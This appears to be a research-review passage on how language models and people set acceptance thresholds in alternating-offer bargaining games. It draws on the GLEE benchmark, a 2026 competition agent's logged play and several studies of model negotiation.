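The competition used a benchmark that Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024) introduced in *GLEE*. In its bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to divide $100, $10,000 or $1 million. Each player has its own discount factor of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 or 1. The deadline is either round 12 or a much later round that the players don't know. Some versions hide each player's discount factor from the other, and some let players send messages with their offers.

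In one sample game, two language models divide $1,000 within ten rounds. Delay costs the first player nothing and the second player 10% per round. The first player offers $100. The second refuses and proposes an even split, calling it the fairest way to start, and the first player accepts. Although the second player appealed to fairness, a selfish player would also have refused the $100, because the second player would make the last offer and backward induction puts its round 1 threshold at about $590. In round 2 the first player's threshold is about $344, so the second player could have offered $156 less.

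Shapira and colleagues also had people play against Gemini 1.5 Flash. They estimated the average earnings, across all versions of the game, of these people and of four language models that played each other.

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings when proposing first | 0.61 | 0.43–0.55 |
| Earnings when responding first | 0.27 | 0.34–0.43 |

When people responded first, the two sides together still earned 0.94 of the pie. Delay therefore reduced the total only slightly, and people earned less mainly because they agreed to small shares. The comparison isn't exact, since people faced only one model and played only 78 of the 384 versions. Shapira and colleagues state Rubinstein's equilibrium share for this game, but they score outcomes by efficiency and equality, not by distance from equilibrium.

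### An agent built to beat the other players

The GLEE Competition (2026) opened the games to both people and agents. Srivastava and Aqlan entered an agent that followed fixed rules and used no language model. It played against people, agents driven by language models and the organisers' own programs, and often had no information about which kind it faced. Some entries that wrote fluent messages also used a formula to set the numbers. Arnold's agent, described in *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026), for example, used a language model only for the text. Therefore, not all the thresholds in this pool were set by language models.

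The competition ranked each payoff against other payoffs from the same role and version of the game. Srivastava and Aqlan's agent calculated its equilibrium share, then adjusted its demand to what other players had earned. It first aimed for a payoff that only a tenth of them had exceeded, and lowered its target as the rounds passed. An early version had followed the equilibrium more closely and offered more than half whenever the opponent would propose last, which was a mistake because most other players settled near an even split.

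The researchers later replayed logged games under different rules. Where the logs determined every reply by the opponent, playing only the equilibrium lowered the agent's score by about 5 to 8 percentile points. Always insisting on an even split lowered it by about the same amount.

### Did each opponent have a single threshold?

Among 19,454 opponents that both accepted and rejected offers, 93.1% gave answers consistent with one threshold. The agent's rules made this result likely whether or not opponents had stable thresholds. The agent was designed to raise its offer above any amount the opponent had already refused, and an acceptance ends the game. As long as the agent follows that rule, the accepted offer is always the largest, so even an opponent that answered at random would appear to have a threshold. An inconsistency can arise only when the agent repeats or lowers an offer. Making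 the offers in random order would be a better test.

The estimated thresholds are more informative. The next table gives their medians for opponents known to be agents, in games with messages and a known deadline where Srivastava and Aqlan's agent had a discount factor of 0.95. The last column is a new calculation by backward induction for a 12-round game, at the point where that agent makes its first offer.

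| Opponent's discount factor | Who makes the last offer | Estimated threshold | Equilibrium threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Their agent | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 1 | Their agent | 0.51–0.52 | 0.23 |
| 0.8 | Opponent | 0.31–0.32 | 0.33 |
| 1 | Opponent | 0.55–0.56 | 1 |

More patient opponents demanded more, as theory predicts. Making the last offer should also raise a fully patient opponent's threshold from 0.23 to the entire pie, but it raised the estimated threshold by only about 0.04. These opponents seem to have responded to the loss from delay without working backwards from the deadline. However, the estimates average over all rounds of a game, while the equilibrium threshold changes from round to round.

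Acceptance thresholds also changed during the competition. In *How Far Can an Agent Push?*, Galat and Rizoiu (2026) found that the rate at which the same named opponents accepted nearly equal offers fell from 45% to 33% in 18 hours. Their agent's predictions worked best when it halved the weight of old observations every four hours. An estimate that pools several days of data can therefore give a threshold that few opponents had at any one time.

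An opponent's offers are weaker evidence of what it will accept than its responses to offers. Arnold's agent inferred how patient an opponent was from the share the opponent demanded. After a single demand, the agent raised its estimate of the opponent's discount factor from 0.82 to 0.92 and replaced a fair opening offer with a large concession.

### Offering half or slightly less

Srivastava and Aqlan ran copies of their agent side by side for 45 hours. One copy always opened by offering exactly half, and the others used the usual rules. In games with hidden discount factors and an unknown deadline, opponents accepted 83% of opening offers of half (774 of 934) and 61% of the usual copies' offers of 0.48 (954 of 1,570).

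The proposer's expected gains from the first round are:

- Offering half: 0.50 × 0.83 = 0.415
- Offering 0.48: 0.52 × 0.61 = 0.317

By giving up another 0.02 of the pie, the proposer gains almost 0.10 on average. In a one-round game, a selfish proposer facing these acceptance rates should clearly offer half. With more rounds, the choice also depends on V, which is what the proposer expects after a refusal, counted in today's value. Half is better when

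0.415 + 0.17·V > 0.317 + 0.39·V, or V < 0.445.

A proposer who expects an even split one round later has V = 0.40 at a discount factor of 0.8, so it should offer half now. At 0.9, offering half and trying 0.48 first are almost equally good, and at 0.95 the proposer should try 0.48 first. The possibility that bargaining drags on or fails lowers V and makes offering half more attractive.

The copies played at the same time but faced different mixes of named opponents, so the difference between 83% and 61% may partly reflect who received the offers. The copy that always opened with half scored about 2.4 percentile points lower overall, but it also accepted low offers early, which may have caused some of the loss. Srivastava and Aqlan kept the even opening only in the versions where it had done better. In later play, its acceptance rate in those versions fell from 46% to 33% with known discount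 factors and from 78% to 74% with hidden ones.

People also accept equal splits more often and more quickly than slightly unequal ones, according to a large 2020 data set cited by Lin and colleagues. The jump at half in the competition could come from people in the pool, from models that learned the same habit from human writing, or from programmers who chose half as a cut-off. A smooth distribution of thresholds can't reproduce such a jump, and Srivastava and Aqlan warn that their estimates are least reliable just below half.

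### Opening offers and delay in untrained models

A responder with a low acceptance threshold loses little if proposers begin with generous offers, but language models with no training in bargaining often do not. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate the price of a house, each against a copy of itself. The buyer would pay up to $235,000 and the seller would take $225,000 or more, but neither knew the other's limit. People given the same task usually settled at $230,000, halfway between the two limits.

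| Player | Typical price | Seller's share of the $10,000 pie |
|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 0.35 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0 |

Shah and colleagues report that the model buyers opened at the seller's limit and that several sellers revealed this limit early. When the researchers varied the two sides' alternatives and time pressure, the opening positions stayed near the extremes. However, they fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers and used the middle of the curve as its opening position, which is a better measure of the general level of the offers than of the first offer. The final prices don't depend on the curve, and they support the main finding that these sellers accepted very little. The untrained buyer that Hua and colleagues started with was less demanding and opened close to the most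 it could pay.

Larger models reached agreement more slowly than theory predicts. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in a supply-chain game with up to ten rounds. The two sides negotiated a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. The models agreed in 98.9% of negotiations but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. Their contracts would have realised 95% of the possible value if agreed without delay, but discounting for the delay reduced this to 66%.

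The strongest models took 3.25 rounds on average to reach agreement, and the weakest took 2.75. But the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, which the strongest never did, so some of the faster agreements may reflect acceptance thresholds that were too low. The models settled modestly faster when delay reduced the value of a deal more, taking 3.39 rounds when both discount factors were 0.9 and 2.63 when the buyer's was 0.4.

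### Self-play, human text or a prompt

A threshold set by a prompt should change when the prompt does. Liang and Xu told both sides the two discount factors, and the factors accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that their experimental design explained. The models weren't trained between conditions, so the instructions must have changed what they offered, what they accepted, or both. But under the same kind of prompt, buyers averaged 40% of the gains when OpenAI models played copies of themselves and 70% when Alibaba's Qwen models did. That difference must come from the models, and could reflect either the human text they learned from or their later training as assistants.

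Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, looked for thresholds copied from human text by changing the responder's payoff for refusing. Twelve fairly small models received a fixed series of offers from 0.10 to 0.50, in both the ordinary ultimatum game and a version in which refusing gave the responder 0.40. In that version, a selfish responder should refuse any offer below 0.40.

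| Model | Behaviour when a refusal paid 0.40 |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill | Refused offers up to 0.37 and accepted 0.40 or more |
| Qwen3-14B | Raised its highest refused offer from 0.25 to 0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | Refused offers up to 0.30 and accepted 0.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | Accepted everything, as it had in the ordinary game |

Bin Tareaf interprets Qwen3-32B's cut-off as a memorised human one, because people are often said to refuse less than about a third of the total. The match is suggestive, but human thresholds vary too much for it alone to show that the model copied one. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) cites one average threshold of 33% and another experiment in which 81% of people accepted splits as uneven as 85–15. Qwen3-32B accepted 0.33 when refusing would have earned it more, which is stronger evidence that it wasn't calculating its payoff. R1-Distill was the only model trained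 to reason step by step, so the test can't show whether such training generally helps.

A threshold acquired in self-play should depend on the training partner and may differ between runs, as it did for the Q-learners. The competition logs can't be used to check this because they contain the opponents' answers but not their training histories. Studies of training for profit compare models before and after training, but they mostly report prices and deal rates, which depend on both one side's offers and the other's threshold. A cleaner experiment would give Bin Tareaf's series of offers to several copies of one model before and after training, with some copies trained against partners that offer 0.3 and others against partners that offer 0.5. If the copies started with the same threshold and ended with different ones that matched their partners' offers, the difference would have come from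 training.
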